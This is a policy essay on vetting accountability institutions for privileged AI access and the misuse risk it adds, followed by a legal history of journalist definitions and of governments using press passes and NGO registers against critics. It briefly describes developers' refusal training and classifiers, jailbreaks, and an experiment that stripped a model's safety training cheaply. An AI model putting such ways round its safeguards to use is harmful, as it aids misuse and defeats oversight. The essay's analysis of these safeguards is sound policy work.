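# Vetting courts, journalists and civil-society groups for privileged AI access, and the misuse risk it adds

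## What privileged AI access is, and who would ask for it

Privileged access to an AI model is any access beyond what the general public gets. The public can use a powerful model only from its release day and up to a usage cap, and the model declines certain requests. The developer usually keeps users' conversations for some weeks in case of abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic run tiers with better terms for customers whose identity they have verified. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, parts of the federal government will get frontier models up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" under a 2026 US executive order.

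Courts, legislatures, journalists and civil-society groups have reasons to ask for better terms too. The term "accountability institution" covers any of these whose work includes checking governments or companies. The grouping comes from political science. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) defines accountability as constraints on a government's use of power, through demands that it justify itself and through possible sanctions. In the paper's terms, courts and legislatures provide horizontal accountability, since they can demand information and punish, while the media and civil society provide diagonal accountability. A journalist can expose misconduct but cannot impose a penalty, so exposure works only if a court, a parliament or the voters act on it. Giving privileged access to courts but not to journalists would therefore weaken both. The paper covers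 only governments, but extending the term to checks on companies seems fair, since the same bodies do that work too.

Forethought argues that courts, journalists and civil-society groups need special access terms because governments will use the most capable AI systems in the military, intelligence, surveillance and policing, while legislatures often lack the access and capacity to keep up. AI companies are poorly placed to make up for this, because government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the provider stores none of the customer's prompts or answers. Unequal funding is another reason for special terms. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal study of AI in government agencies, warns that sophisticated parties will spend more on better systems and on running them, and that AI could reproduce existing inequalities of access.

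Three hypothetical applicants show how much the requests can vary. The first is a small laboratory that examines spyware on dissidents' phones. The second is an appeal court hearing a case against an AI company. The third is a freelance reporter in exile who has received a large leak of government documents from their home country.

### Five kinds of access

Early access means use of a model before its public release. It is worth very little to the appeal court, but the laboratory could use it to find out what a new model does to phone security before spyware makers can. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 proposal for giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers have, describes a similar scenario in which a developer gives vetted security researchers early use of an agent that finds flaws in open-source software, so that they can repair the code before the agent's broader release. The risk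 is that anyone with early access to the agent can also exploit the flaws before they are fixed.

The reporter most needs higher usage limits. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists a price of $3 per million input tokens (word fragments) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. If the leak ran to a million pages of roughly 500 tokens each, reading it once at that price would have cost about $1,500. Long answers and repeated readings would multiply the bill, but a freelancer could plausibly raise the money and still hit the usage cap.

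Letting a user process more documents adds little misuse risk, because the model still declines the same requests as the public version. Developers do treat high volume as a warning sign, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework, which provides for identity screening of "users with high output needs" and for caps on requests. These precautions make some sense, because high volume helps someone who runs scams at scale or who tries thousands of phrasings until one gets past the safeguards.

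Fewer refusals, by contrast, give the recipient real uplift, which is the increase in a user's ability to do harm over what they could do with other available tools. The laboratory wants the model to take a piece of spyware apart, explain which flaw in the phone it used and rebuild the attack to confirm the finding, and a spyware vendor would make the same request. Fewer refusals on biological work are riskier still, and few accountability institutions need them. A newspaper that wants to know whether a model gives out weapons-relevant instructions, for example, can have a specialist check and never hold the instructions itself.

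*Asymmetry by Design* gives two ways to limit privileged access. The developer can lift a restriction only for a specific, justified use, with extra monitoring, or it can supply a version of the model that is good at cybersecurity and little else, so that anyone who stole it would get no help with biology. The second option depends on capability-removal techniques that still need research.

Less logging protects the reporter's sources, the dissidents whose phones the laboratory holds, and the judges whose draft opinions should not sit on a litigant's servers. Providers already sell versions of reduced logging. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, can approve customers for monitoring that excludes their content, and also offers zero data retention. Google documents a 90-day standard tier of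 abuse monitoring on its Vertex AI cloud service and a 60-day tier for designated models such as Claude Mythos.

Removing the log makes a wrongdoer harder to catch but doesn't make the model more capable, so the danger depends on what other access the recipient has. Zero retention is a modest concession on a standard model with its refusals intact, but a large one on a model that will write working exploits. As a middle ground, the provider can keep login records and request counts, which can reveal a hijacked account without exposing any text.

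Deep access covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), the company's internal records, such as test results and incident reports, and staff who can answer questions. These carry very different risks. A recipient with a copy of the weights can run the model without logging or usage limits, and Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer can no longer monitor, throttle or revoke that copy. The recipient can also make the model refuse less. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model, for under $200 of computing.

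Examining weights on the developer's own machines is much safer. *Asymmetry by Design* lists inspecting a model's parameters among the permissions unlikely to affect the model's cyber capabilities, and gives protecting trade secrets as a reason to restrict inspection. Most of what the appeal court would want is also much safer. Incident reports and sworn answers from engineers give a judge almost no power to attack anyone, although a leaked report describing a weakness in the safeguards could help someone else do so.

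Most of the misuse risk therefore comes from fewer refusals and from copies of the weights. Of the three applicants, only the laboratory has a strong case for fewer refusals, and none obviously needs a copy of the weights.

### How a request is refused today

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers that Google DeepMind relies on, and other large developers use similar ones. It defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. That last condition fits a criminal well but fits less well when the user is investigating the developer, because the developer may come to count its own embarrassment as harm.

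The outermost layer is the usage policy, a contract that forbids certain uses and lets the developer close an account, but stops nothing by itself. After the main training, the developer also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs called classifiers then score the traffic for probable harm, and the developer can block an answer or investigate the account. Human reviewers may also read some content, and an account that often sets off the monitors can lose access.

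How a developer relaxes these layers for one customer depends on the layer. It can amend the contract for a single court. It can also switch a classifier off for a single account, because the classifier sits outside the model. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so the developer must either serve a differently trained version or teach the model to recognise that a user has clearance. Switching off classifiers removes more protection than the change in settings suggests, because users can sometimes talk a model out of its trained refusals (a "jailbreak").

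### What a vetting process consists of

Vetting starts with an eligibility rule, which settles who may apply. A status test is based on an applicant's employer, licence or registration, while a function test is based on their work. The exiled reporter fails most status tests but passes most function tests. Gatekeepers, who decide which applicants get a tier, have often skipped setting an eligibility rule. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, noted that OpenAI's safety framework at the time referred to restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. The 2026 executive order doesn't define "trusted partner" either.

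The next step is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice taken from banking in which the provider verifies who customers are and what they intend before serving them. In *Asymmetry by Design*, the developer or a third party verifies an organisation's legal status, assesses its security practices and runs background checks on named staff. An appeal court could easily meet most of these requirements, but the laboratory may have four employees and no security department.

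An identity check proves who a person is, but not that they are a journalist. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) partly address this by suggesting that an organisation that is not the authoritative source for a fact about a user might accept an attestation from a body that is. The guidelines suggest the same approach where a user needs a pseudonym. A court could vouch for its clerks this way, and a press union could confirm that an applicant is a working reporter without passing on their name. Applicants who lack sufficient evidence of identity, such as an exile whose government has cancelled her passport, need further support, and NIST expects identity providers to document how they will provide it.

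The remaining parts apply after the admission decision. Limits set which model a recipient can use, for which kinds of request, how much and for how long. Monitoring checks that the use matches the stated purpose, and may involve periodic revalidation. Revocation ends access when the use doesn't match. Kembery and Reed want developers to commit in advance to the conditions under which they would grant or withdraw access, which would at least make a sudden withdrawal from a critic easier to spot. An appeal lets a rejected or expelled applicant put the case to someone other than the person who decided it. *Asymmetry by Design* does not include an appeal in its steps for managing identity and access. That may be tolerable for a security firm, but an appeal is close to the most important part for a newspaper that has just published something unwelcome about the gatekeeper.

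### Two errors and three added risks

Any vetting process can admit an impostor, an applicant who falsely claims to be, or to work for, an eligible institution. It can also reject an honest applicant. NIST requires US federal agencies to assess, for their online services, the harm of letting an impostor in and the harm of barriers that keep a legitimate person out.

Stricter vetting keeps out more impostors but also rejects more honest applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 20 are impostors. A check that stops 90% of impostors and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants lets in 2 impostors and turns away 49 honest people. A stricter check that stops 95% of impostors and wrongly rejects 15% of honest applicants lets in 1 impostor and turns away 147 honest people. The stricter check therefore rejects 98 more honest applicants to keep out one more impostor. That may be worthwhile for a tier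 that unlocks help with dangerous biology, but it is clearly not for a tier that only raises the usage cap.

Wrongful admissions are also easier to notice than wrongful rejections. An impostor who gets access may cause an incident that people blame on the gatekeeper, but when a reporter is refused access, the only result is a story that never reaches readers. Gatekeepers left to themselves will therefore probably reject too many applicants.

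Even a perfect list of recipients would add three kinds of risk. The first is misuse by the recipient, as when a laboratory employee sells exploits on the side. The second is leakage from the recipient, as when a clerk passes on a confidential safety report, or an intruder steals exploit code that a model wrote for a newsroom from its badly protected server. The third is impersonation, either by an applicant with a false identity or by a thief who takes over a real recipient's account. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* also lists social engineering, the use of deception or coercion, among the threats to identity checks, and people who investigate governments are natural targets for it. Good vetting before access is granted helps most against false applicants and much less against a security breach two years later.

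This leaves open who should do the vetting. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests a third party where the developer has a conflict of interest, such as when the applicant is a competitor. The conflict is much stronger when the applicant is a court about to rule against the developer. Toh and Jain would have regulating bodies such as national AI safety institutes administer access, which would help that court but do little for a group that investigates the government. Each additional recipient adds to the risk that a dangerous capability or a secret will leak, but whoever draws up the list can always cite security as the reason for leaving out their critics.

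## Who counts as a journalist or a civil-society group: legal tests from 1972 to 2026

A gatekeeper has less room to exclude critics when someone else has already defined who qualifies. American judges have struggled for more than fifty years to define who counts as a journalist. Reporters kept claiming a privilege that other witnesses lack, the right not to reveal their sources, and the courts had to decide who could claim it.

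### Tests from the American courts

In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the cases of three reporters whom grand juries had called to testify. One of them, Paul Branzburg, had watched people make hashish while reporting a newspaper story and refused to name them. The Court held that the First Amendment gives reporters no right to withhold relevant answers from a grand jury acting in good faith.

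One of the Court's reasons was that a privilege for journalists would eventually force judges to decide who is a journalist. The Court called this "a questionable procedure", because press freedom belongs to a lonely pamphleteer with a mimeograph as much as to a big-city publisher. It added that lecturers, pollsters, novelists, academic researchers and dramatists also inform the public, and that almost any author could claim to depend on confidential sources.

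A footnote describes the risk that criminals could set up a sham newspaper to escape questioning. A judge might easily spot the sham by examining what it printed, but the First Amendment ordinarily forbids that. A private AI developer is under no such restriction and can judge applicants by their articles. This helps it catch shams but also lets it mark down an outlet for its opinions.

The Court left Congress and the states free to write their own definitions. Maryland had passed the first "shield law" for reporters in 1896. Many shield laws use status tests. Kentucky's law covered people who worked for, or had a connection with, the newspaper or broadcaster that published the information. New York's law protected a "professional journalist", and in *People v. LeGrand* (1979) a state appeals court denied protection to a book author because he was not a professional journalist.

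Lower federal courts read *Branzburg* as leaving room for a limited privilege, so they had to define who could claim it, which the Supreme Court had avoided doing. The leading example is *Martha Von Bulow v. Claus Von Bulow* (1987), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. A jury had acquitted Claus von Bulow of trying to murder his wife. In a later civil suit, the wife's side demanded that his companion, Andrea Reynolds, hand over her notes on the trial, the manuscript of her unpublished book and the investigators' reports she had commissioned on the wife's children. Reynolds claimed the journalist's privilege. She produced a press card from Polish Radio and Television and said that the *New York Post* had issued her a press pass for the trial.

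The Second Circuit rejected Reynolds's claim by applying a function test. A person who claims the privilege must prove that they intended to inform the public when they began gathering the information. Reynolds had ordered the reports mainly to help clear von Bulow. The test doesn't require a particular medium or prior experience, so a novice who planned to publish a handbill could qualify. The court cited an earlier case in which another appeals court had let a documentary film-maker seek the privilege although he was not a salaried newspaper reporter.

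The tests in the two New York cases err in opposite directions. A gatekeeper who relied on press cards would have admitted Reynolds, while the state's professional test excluded an author without settling whether the book was journalism.

In *In re Madden* (1998), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia narrowed the function test by requiring investigative reporting and news gathering as well as the early intent to publish. Mark Madden, who recorded commentary for a professional wrestling company's paid telephone hotline, had refused to name his sources in a lawsuit between two wrestling companies. According to the Reporters Committee's *Wrestling hotline owner not protected by reporter's privilege* (1998), the judges repeated the Supreme Court's doubts about defining journalists but found this case easy because Madden had called himself "an entertainer, not a reporter".

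These function tests depend on powers that an AI company lacks. Reynolds gave a deposition, and the trial judge could order her to hand over documents and fine her $500 a day for refusing. An AI company's access team has only an application form and whatever it can find online. It also has to decide before the applicant has done the work, when a false statement of intent is hardest to disprove.

The emphasis on early intent also suits reporters better than civil-society groups. A laboratory may examine a dissident's phone only because the owner is frightened, then decide to publish after it finds something. A strict reading of the *von Bulow* test would exclude that work, although this is the kind of work that exposes spyware. For AI access, a regular practice of publishing findings would be a better criterion than the intent behind each investigation.

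Meeting a legal definition of "journalist" doesn't guarantee any benefit. Vanessa Leggett, who was researching a murder on her own for a book, was jailed for contempt after refusing to give her material to a grand jury. FindLaw's *Vanessa Leggett Serves Maximum Jail Time, First Amendment-Based Reporter's Privilege Under Seige* recounts that the federal appeals court only briefly addressed whether she was a journalist, because it held that the First Amendment didn't protect her even if she was.

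### International law on licensing journalists

The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, uses the function test. In General Comment 34 (2011), it describes journalism as a function that bloggers and other self-publishers share with full-time reporters, and it considers general state registration or licensing of journalists incompatible with the treaty. It allows limited accreditation only where journalists need it for privileged access to certain places or events, and the state must apply objective criteria without discrimination.

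A tier of AI access is much like the cases this exception covers. A parliament has limited seats in its press gallery, and a developer has reasons to limit how many people can use a model that writes exploits. The comparison isn't exact, because the exception covers places and events rather than tools, and the treaty binds states rather than companies. The treaty would apply more directly to a government that chose the recipients.

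The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave the fullest argument against licensing in Advisory Opinion OC-5/85 (1985), on a Costa Rican law that allowed only members of a professional association, the *colegio*, to practise journalism. Only graduates in certain fields could join. The government argued that every profession in the country worked this way and that membership enforced ethical standards. The *colegio* added that licensing protected journalists from the owners of the mass media.

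The Court accepted that states may organise professions through such associations, but held that journalism differs from law and medicine. Journalists' work consists of seeking, receiving and imparting information, which the American Convention on Human Rights protects as a right. No single right covers all of a doctor's or lawyer's work in this way. A professional journalist is someone who exercises free expression regularly and for pay, so a licensing requirement for journalists makes people get permission to use a right they already have.

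The Court took the argument about media owners more seriously, since it agreed that journalists' independence needs protection. But a restriction on expression must be necessary, not just useful. A state could pass a law protecting the independence of anyone who practises journalism, without limiting who may practise it.

An AI access tier doesn't forbid anyone from reporting, so the opinion doesn't rule it out. Its reasoning would apply more strongly if reporters came to need the tier, for example to get through large leaks, because refusing them access would then start to resemble refusing a licence. The Court also observed that media monopolies or oligopolies can restrict expression without any action by the state. It was referring to media owners, but a market with a handful of leading AI developers raises a similar worry.

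### Europe's declaration system

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, contains the closest existing model for AI access. Under Article 18, private companies give media outlets better treatment than ordinary users, and the companies themselves process the claims. The duty falls on very large online platforms, those with over 45 million monthly users in the EU. It works in steps:

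1. The platform builds a form through which an outlet can declare itself a media service provider.
2. The outlet declares that it meets the listed conditions. It must disclose who owns it, be editorially independent of governments and political parties, and answer to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body such as a press council. It must also keep any AI-generated content under human review.
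3. The platform accepts or rejects the declaration. As WAM's *European Commission issues guidelines to protect media content on online platforms* (2026) reports, platforms can consult regulators when in doubt, and civil-society organisations, including fact-checkers, have a part in reviewing declarations.
4. Before it removes an accepted outlet's content for breaking platform rules, the platform must give its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026). Illegal content falls outside this protection.
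5. The platform must handle the outlet's complaints with priority. An outlet that believes the platform keeps restricting it without good reason can demand formal talks.

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2026, six months after the article began to apply. On 22 April the Media Board (2026), which brings together Europe's national media regulators, described the declaration form as a key condition for the safeguards. infoLibre's report on the statement, *La UE le dice a Meta, Google, X y TikTok*, noted that none of the large platforms had yet built one. Without the form, an outlet could meet every condition and still be unable to claim the protection.

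The platforms have since published their first transparency reports on how often they act against media content. Pitz (2026), in *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt* ("A privilege that barely arrives"), finds that the figures are incomplete, so outsiders still can't tell how well the system works. Van Drunen (2026), in *Institutionalising platform dependence*, blames the Act's design. The Act leaves crucial procedures to the platforms, which van Drunen argues may entrench the power over journalism that it was supposed to limit, and van Drunen calls for structural measures instead. The delay over the form supports this criticism of the design. A developer could likewise publish generous eligibility rules for journalists but never staff the office that reads their applications.

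While the Act was still a draft, EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, warned that propaganda outlets could declare themselves media and gain protection from moderation. The final Act's conditions and the role it gives regulators reduce this danger, but an outlet can still make a false declaration, and the platform has to notice it.

The harm from a false declaration depends on what the impostor gains. Here the gain is a day's delay before a platform removes a post, which can matter a great deal in the last days of an election campaign but doesn't give anyone a new ability. Self-declaration with spot checks would also be tolerable for a tier that only raises a usage cap, but it would be reckless for one in which the AI refuses fewer requests about cyberattacks.

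### Publishers in Britain and a certificate for newsrooms

Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) gives similar protection to a "recognised news publisher", but its definition is stricter. The BBC, the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C and licensed broadcasters of news qualify automatically. Any other publisher must have news as its main purpose, follow a standards code, have a complaints procedure and a business address in the United Kingdom, and disclose who controls it. More than one person must create its material, and someone must exercise editorial control. The Act excludes banned terrorist organisations and entities under sanctions.

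The requirement for more than one author shuts out every one-person news site, however good it is. An exile newsroom in Vilnius can qualify only if it also has a British address. The automatic route, by contrast, is too broad. The Russian state broadcaster RT would have qualified through it until the British regulator revoked its licence in March 2022.

The Journalism Trust Initiative, a standard that Reporters Without Borders developed with other media organisations, does not rely on a state. A newsroom publishes its answers to detailed questions about its ownership, income, editorial guidelines and corrections. It can then pay an outside auditor to certify that it does what it claims. The certificate covers the newsroom's process, not the truth of its stories.

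This has advantages for AI access because neither the developer nor a government decides who passes, and an exile newsroom can apply from anywhere. But an audit costs money and takes staff time, and the standard is written for organisations, so it leaves out freelancers. A disciplined propaganda outlet could also document its procedures well, though it would find it harder to answer honestly about its ownership and funding.

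People who report on video platforms fall between these categories. Voxeurop's *Influencers or journalists?* argues that the EU's Digital Fairness Act defines an influencer only as someone who sells, which leaves those who report and explain the news on YouTube or TikTok with legal liability but no voice. They may reach more people than a certified local newspaper, but they would fail most tests built for newsrooms.

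### Civil-society groups

No court definition of a civil-society group is as influential as the *von Bulow* test for journalists, so gatekeepers usually rely on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Genuine groups that fail | How an impostor could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A legal entity exists and has named officers | Informal networks, and exile groups that lost their registration at home | Register a shell organisation |
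| Tax or charity status | An authority has accepted the group's stated purposes | Political campaigners, new groups, one-person projects | Use a real charity as a front |
| Record of work | The group has published findings, testified or brought cases over several years | New groups, and groups that work in confidence | Build up a false record, or take over an old group's name |
| Funding disclosure | Who pays for the work | Groups whose donors would face reprisals | Pass the money through intermediaries |

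Registration is easy to check, but governments can take it away from groups they dislike. Tax status is also a flawed test, because many systems reserve it for non-political purposes. In *McGovern v. Attorney-General* (1981), an English court held that a trust set up by Amnesty International could not be a charity, partly because its aims included pressing governments to release prisoners of conscience. Groups that hold governments to account routinely press them in this way, so a gatekeeper who insists on charity status will favour groups that provide services over those that criticise.

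A record of work is the best single test of the four because it is the closest match to what privileged access is meant to support. It also takes the longest to acquire, and a group that starts investigating a new abuse next month won't have one. Funding disclosure is a good supplement. A spyware vendor can assemble a respectable research record because it employs experts in phone vulnerabilities, but it will find it harder to explain who funds it. The gatekeeper doesn't need to publish the funding sources, and a group with vulnerable donors could name them only to an independent intermediary.

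### The three applicants

The appeal court takes almost no effort to identify, because its existence is a matter of public record and a telephone call can confirm a request. It is harder to decide which people at the court should get access and for what. The judges hearing the case against the AI company clearly need access, as do their clerks, but an IT contractor probably doesn't, and a clerk shouldn't use the account for private work. In a legislature, it also matters who may make the request. If only committee chairs can ask for access, the governing party may control it, leaving opposition members, who have the strongest motive to question ministers, dependent on that party.

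A status test therefore works well for courts, except that it also admits a court that a government has packed with loyalists. A function test could in theory exclude such a court, but the gatekeeper would have to judge whether the court really checks power, and a developer should not evaluate the judges in a case to which it is a party. Occasionally admitting a captured court seems the smaller error, particularly since courts rarely need the more dangerous kinds of access.

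The status test is at its worst with the exiled reporter. It would reject her but admit a reporter at her home government's broadcaster, who has a salary, an office and a valid press card, and who might use the access to help find the exile's source.

A function test corrects the first mistake if she has published before. It corrects the second only if the gatekeeper reads the broadcaster's work and is willing to say that state propaganda isn't journalism, and the Supreme Court wanted judges to avoid that sort of judgement on content. The test also creates a new problem, because she may have to describe the leak to prove her purpose, and the description alone could expose her source. She would do better to rely on her past work and on someone who can vouch for her, and say nothing about the current story.

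The spyware laboratory passes a status test if a university hosts it, but fails if the same four people work from a rented room without registering. A spyware vendor with a registered research foundation also passes. A test of technical skill wouldn't separate the laboratory from the vendor, since both can take a phone apart. A record of publishing findings, notifying victims and reporting flaws to phone makers would separate them, because a vendor that did this would destroy its own product. The laboratory would still fail this test in its first year, and the gatekeeper could reasonably start it on a tier where the AI's usual refusals still apply.

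A gatekeeper can also combine the tests. Accepting applicants who pass either one lets the reporter in, along with impostors who can pass only the easier test. Requiring both keeps out more impostors but repeats the status test's errors, including rejecting the reporter. For higher usage limits, passing either test should be enough. For fewer refusals on cyber work, a long public record should count for more than a certificate, and a laboratory with such a record shouldn't be rejected merely because it never registered.

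## Press cards and NGO registers as tools of government control

Every test of who counts as a journalist or a civil-society group assumes that the gatekeeper applies it honestly. Governments have often used press cards and NGO registers against journalists and civil-society groups, even when the cards and registers were created for innocent reasons. For example, an office issues press passes because a building needs guarding or a room has only a dozen seats. Reporters then organise their work around the pass, and editors assign staff who have one. Once a reporter can't do her job without a pass, the office can punish her by taking it away, and colleagues who fear losing theirs may soften their coverage.

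Officials use a few simple features of press-card and NGO registration rules to control journalists and civil-society groups. Vague criteria, such as "reasons of security", let them reach whatever result they want. Periodic renewal lets them end someone's access by doing nothing. If they don't have to give reasons, neither the applicant nor a judge can see the motive. If there is no appeal, a bad decision stands.

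### The White House pass

In 1966 the Secret Service, which guards the US president, blocked a White House press pass for Robert Sherrill, the Washington correspondent of *The Nation*. He already had credentials for the press galleries of Congress, where an association of correspondents decides who gets in. When he asked why he had been refused, officials said they couldn't tell him. According to Judge McGowan's opinion in *Robert Sherrill v. H. Stuart Knight* (1977), Sherrill waited more than five years for written notice of the decision. He learned of one reason, a fine for assault in Florida, from a letter refusing his request for documents. The others, which emerged only after he sued, included an allegation by the Florida governor's press secretary, apparently the man he had assaulted, that Sherrill was "mentally unbalanced".

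The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that once the White House has opened press facilities to Washington's journalists, it can't shut one out arbitrarily, though a president may choose whom to speak to and need not run a press room at all. The court required the Secret Service to publish the standard it actually used, tell rejected applicants the facts against them, let them respond, and give a written decision with reasons. The written reasons would show whether the agency had relied on undisclosed information or answered the rebuttal irrationally. The court didn't order the White House to give Sherrill a pass.

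The trial judge had also demanded "narrow and specific" standards. The appeals court relaxed this requirement and let the Secret Service consider only whether the applicant was a serious enough physical danger to the president or his family to justify exclusion. That test leaves plenty of room for judgement, but it doesn't allow the Secret Service to refuse people over what they have written.

Later courts have applied the decision to punishments as well as refusals. The *Karem Opinion* (2019) concerned a *Playboy* correspondent whose pass the press secretary had suspended after a brief argument in the Rose Garden. The judge found that the correspondent would probably win his case, because nobody had given him fair notice that such behaviour could lead to a suspension.

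### The fight over the press pool

The *Sherrill* rules cover the briefing room but may not cover the places where reporters get closest to the president. More than a thousand journalists hold White House passes. About 1% of them at a time join the "pool", the group that enters the Oval Office or flies on Air Force One and reports back to everyone else. For decades the White House Correspondents' Association, a private body of reporters, chose the pool.

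In February 2025 the White House shut the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, out of these spaces because its style guide still used the name "Gulf of Mexico" after President Trump had renamed it the Gulf of America. Two weeks later the White House began choosing the members of the press pool itself. Officials made room for newer outlets, many of them openly pro-Trump (Polantz, Cole and Stelter, 2025, *White House ban on Associated Press can continue, appeals court rules*).

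A trial judge ordered the White House in April 2025 to stop excluding the Associated Press (AP) for its viewpoint. A week later the White House abolished the press pool seat reserved for news agencies. The new policy didn't mention AP, and the judge accepted it as neutral on its face. AP could still enter the pool sometimes, but far less often than before, so the White House kept much of the punishment while complying with the order.

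The D.C. Circuit then suspended most of the order. In *Associated Press v. Taylor Budowich* (2025), two of the three judges reasoned that the Oval Office is a workspace the government has never opened for private speech, so the president may consider a journalist's views when deciding whom to admit, just as he may when granting interviews. They left AP's access to the larger East Room in place. The full court declined to reconsider in July 2025, and The Spokesman-Review's *Appeals court lets White House exclude Associated Press* noted that none of its 11 active judges recorded a dissent. The appeal was still pending on 2 December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Severe Retaliation'*, so a supposedly temporary ruling has governed AP's access for almost eighteen months.

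On this reasoning, legal protection weakens as access becomes scarcer and more valuable. That is a poor precedent for AI access, because the most privileged tiers will have the fewest places.

On 18 September 2026 Trump imposed a broader ban, barring CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House, and more than 70 journalists lost their passes. Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, temporarily restored the passes on 24 September. NPR's *Judge orders Trump administration to restore journalists' access to White House* (2026) reports that Trump had blamed "two years of unfair and negative coverage", while his lawyers later argued that the outlets had endangered national security. After the ban, the White House sent each outlet a list of reports it objected to. The Associated Press reported in *Judge hears arguments without immediately ruling in lawsuit over White House ban* that one item on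 Politico's list appeared to come from a background briefing the White House had arranged.

Kelly issued a longer-lasting injunction on 13 October. NPR's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026) reports that he found probable violations of free speech and due process, and held that letters sent after the punishment couldn't make up for the lack of prior warning. He added that the government still has some power to act when its real aim is to protect classified information. The administration appealed the next day.

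The injunction didn't settle who gets into the pool, and the White House has continued to exclude the three outlets. TheWrap's *White House Again Bars CNN From Press Pool* reported that CNN had missed six Air Force One assignments since the ban and Politico had missed two. At the December hearing on the exclusions, Kelly suggested that it might not matter much which reporters were in the pool, since the public would still get the pictures. But on one Thursday in November, when it was CNN's turn to film for all the networks, the White House left CNN off the schedule and there was no television pool. Who is in the pool also affects which questions the president hears, and the remaining reporters know why their colleagues were excluded.

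### The Pentagon's badges

In October 2025 the Defense Department introduced press-badge rules that, according to NPR, required news outlets to agree to withhold reports that officials hadn't authorised in advance. Dozens of reporters handed in their badges instead of signing. Fox News and Newsmax refused along with *The New York Times*, so the objection extended beyond the administration's usual critics.

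The *Times* sued in December, and Judge Paul Friedman blocked the main restrictions on 20 March 2026. The Pentagon responded by closing the "Correspondents' Corridor", where reporters had their desks, and requiring an escort for every journalist in the building. Friedman ruled against this policy too on 9 April, finding that the Pentagon had merely "invoked slightly different language" (Blackburn, 2026, *Federal appeals court allows Pentagon to temporarily require escorts for journalists*).

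The D.C. Circuit let the escort rule continue while the government appealed. One judge dissented because reporters can hardly verify sources or have candid conversations with an escort beside them (Associated Press, 2026, *Pentagon can require reporters to be escorted during appeal process, judges rule*). A panel sided with the Pentagon again on 16 July (Singh, 2026, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists*). The court heard further argument on 16 November. *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'* (Dreid, 2026) quotes one judge's view that the Pentagon had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing". The rule had still not received a final ruling.

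The safeguards from *Sherrill* are of little use against the escort rule. They protect an individual whom the gatekeeper singles out, but the rule makes access worse for everyone, so there is no individual decision to explain. It still hurts reporters who meet confidential sources much more than those who collect official statements.

The Pentagon says that unauthorised disclosures have fallen meaningfully since the policy began. That may be true, and some leaks do endanger lives. But the fall could equally mean that officials have stopped telling reporters about waste or illegality, and nobody can tell from the number alone which kind of leak has fallen. An AI developer would have the same problem if it judged its access scheme by how few embarrassing findings came out of it.

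### Registers of civil-society groups

Governments can do more damage with an NGO register than with press cards, because an organisation that loses its registration may also lose its bank account, its staff and its legal right to exist.

Russia expanded its register of "foreign agents" in stages. A 2012 law required NGOs that received foreign money and engaged in "political activity" to register under that label, which in Russian suggests spying. Hardly any did, so in 2014 parliament let the Justice Ministry register them without their consent. One of the first was Ecodefence, an environmental group that had campaigned against a nuclear power station. Later laws extended the label to media outlets and individuals, and since 2022 the ministry has needed to show only "foreign influence", not foreign money. By the end of 2025 it had put more than 1,000 people and organisations on the register.

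A listed organisation must label its publications, file extra reports and undergo extra inspections, and each duty creates a new way to break the law. In December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ordered the closure of the main organisation of Memorial, a human-rights group that documented Soviet repression, chiefly because it had left the label off some of its material.

In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), a case brought by 73 organisations, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's foreign-agent law violated their freedom of association. The court held that the law defined "political activity" so broadly that groups couldn't predict what it covered, and that officials could treat any foreign money as foreign control without showing that the donor had directed anything. It also found the fines and closures disproportionate. Russia had been expelled from the Council of Europe,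 the court's parent body, three months before the judgment and has refused to carry it out.

India relies more on renewal. Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010, an NGO must register with the Home Ministry to receive foreign money and renew its registration every five years. The ministry told parliament in 2022 that it had cancelled 6,677 registrations between 2017 and 2021. Nearly 6,000 more lapsed at the start of 2022, 179 because the ministry had refused renewal and the rest because the NGOs had not applied in time. Some of those NGOs had presumably closed or stopped seeking foreign money, so the totals overstate how many critics officials silenced. Individual cases are more worrying. Oxfam India lost its registration in the 2022 round, and the Centre for Policy Research, a leading think tank, lost its in 2024.

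Nicaragua's government has been the least selective about which groups it closes. On 19 August 2024 it cancelled 1,500 organisations in a single order, many of them religious, and said they had failed to file financial reports. United Nations bodies count more than 5,000 closures since the protests of 2018. Filing accounts is an ordinary duty, but human-rights monitors have reported that officials refused to accept some groups' documents and then closed them for not submitting any.

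Within a year, Georgia went from requiring groups to disclose foreign funding to requiring government approval for foreign grants. A law that took effect in August 2024 required NGOs and media outlets with more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power", with fines for those that refused. In April 2025 parliament passed a second law, with prison sentences of up to five years, and amended the rules on grants so that foreign donors needed the government's approval.

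### What comparative research can show

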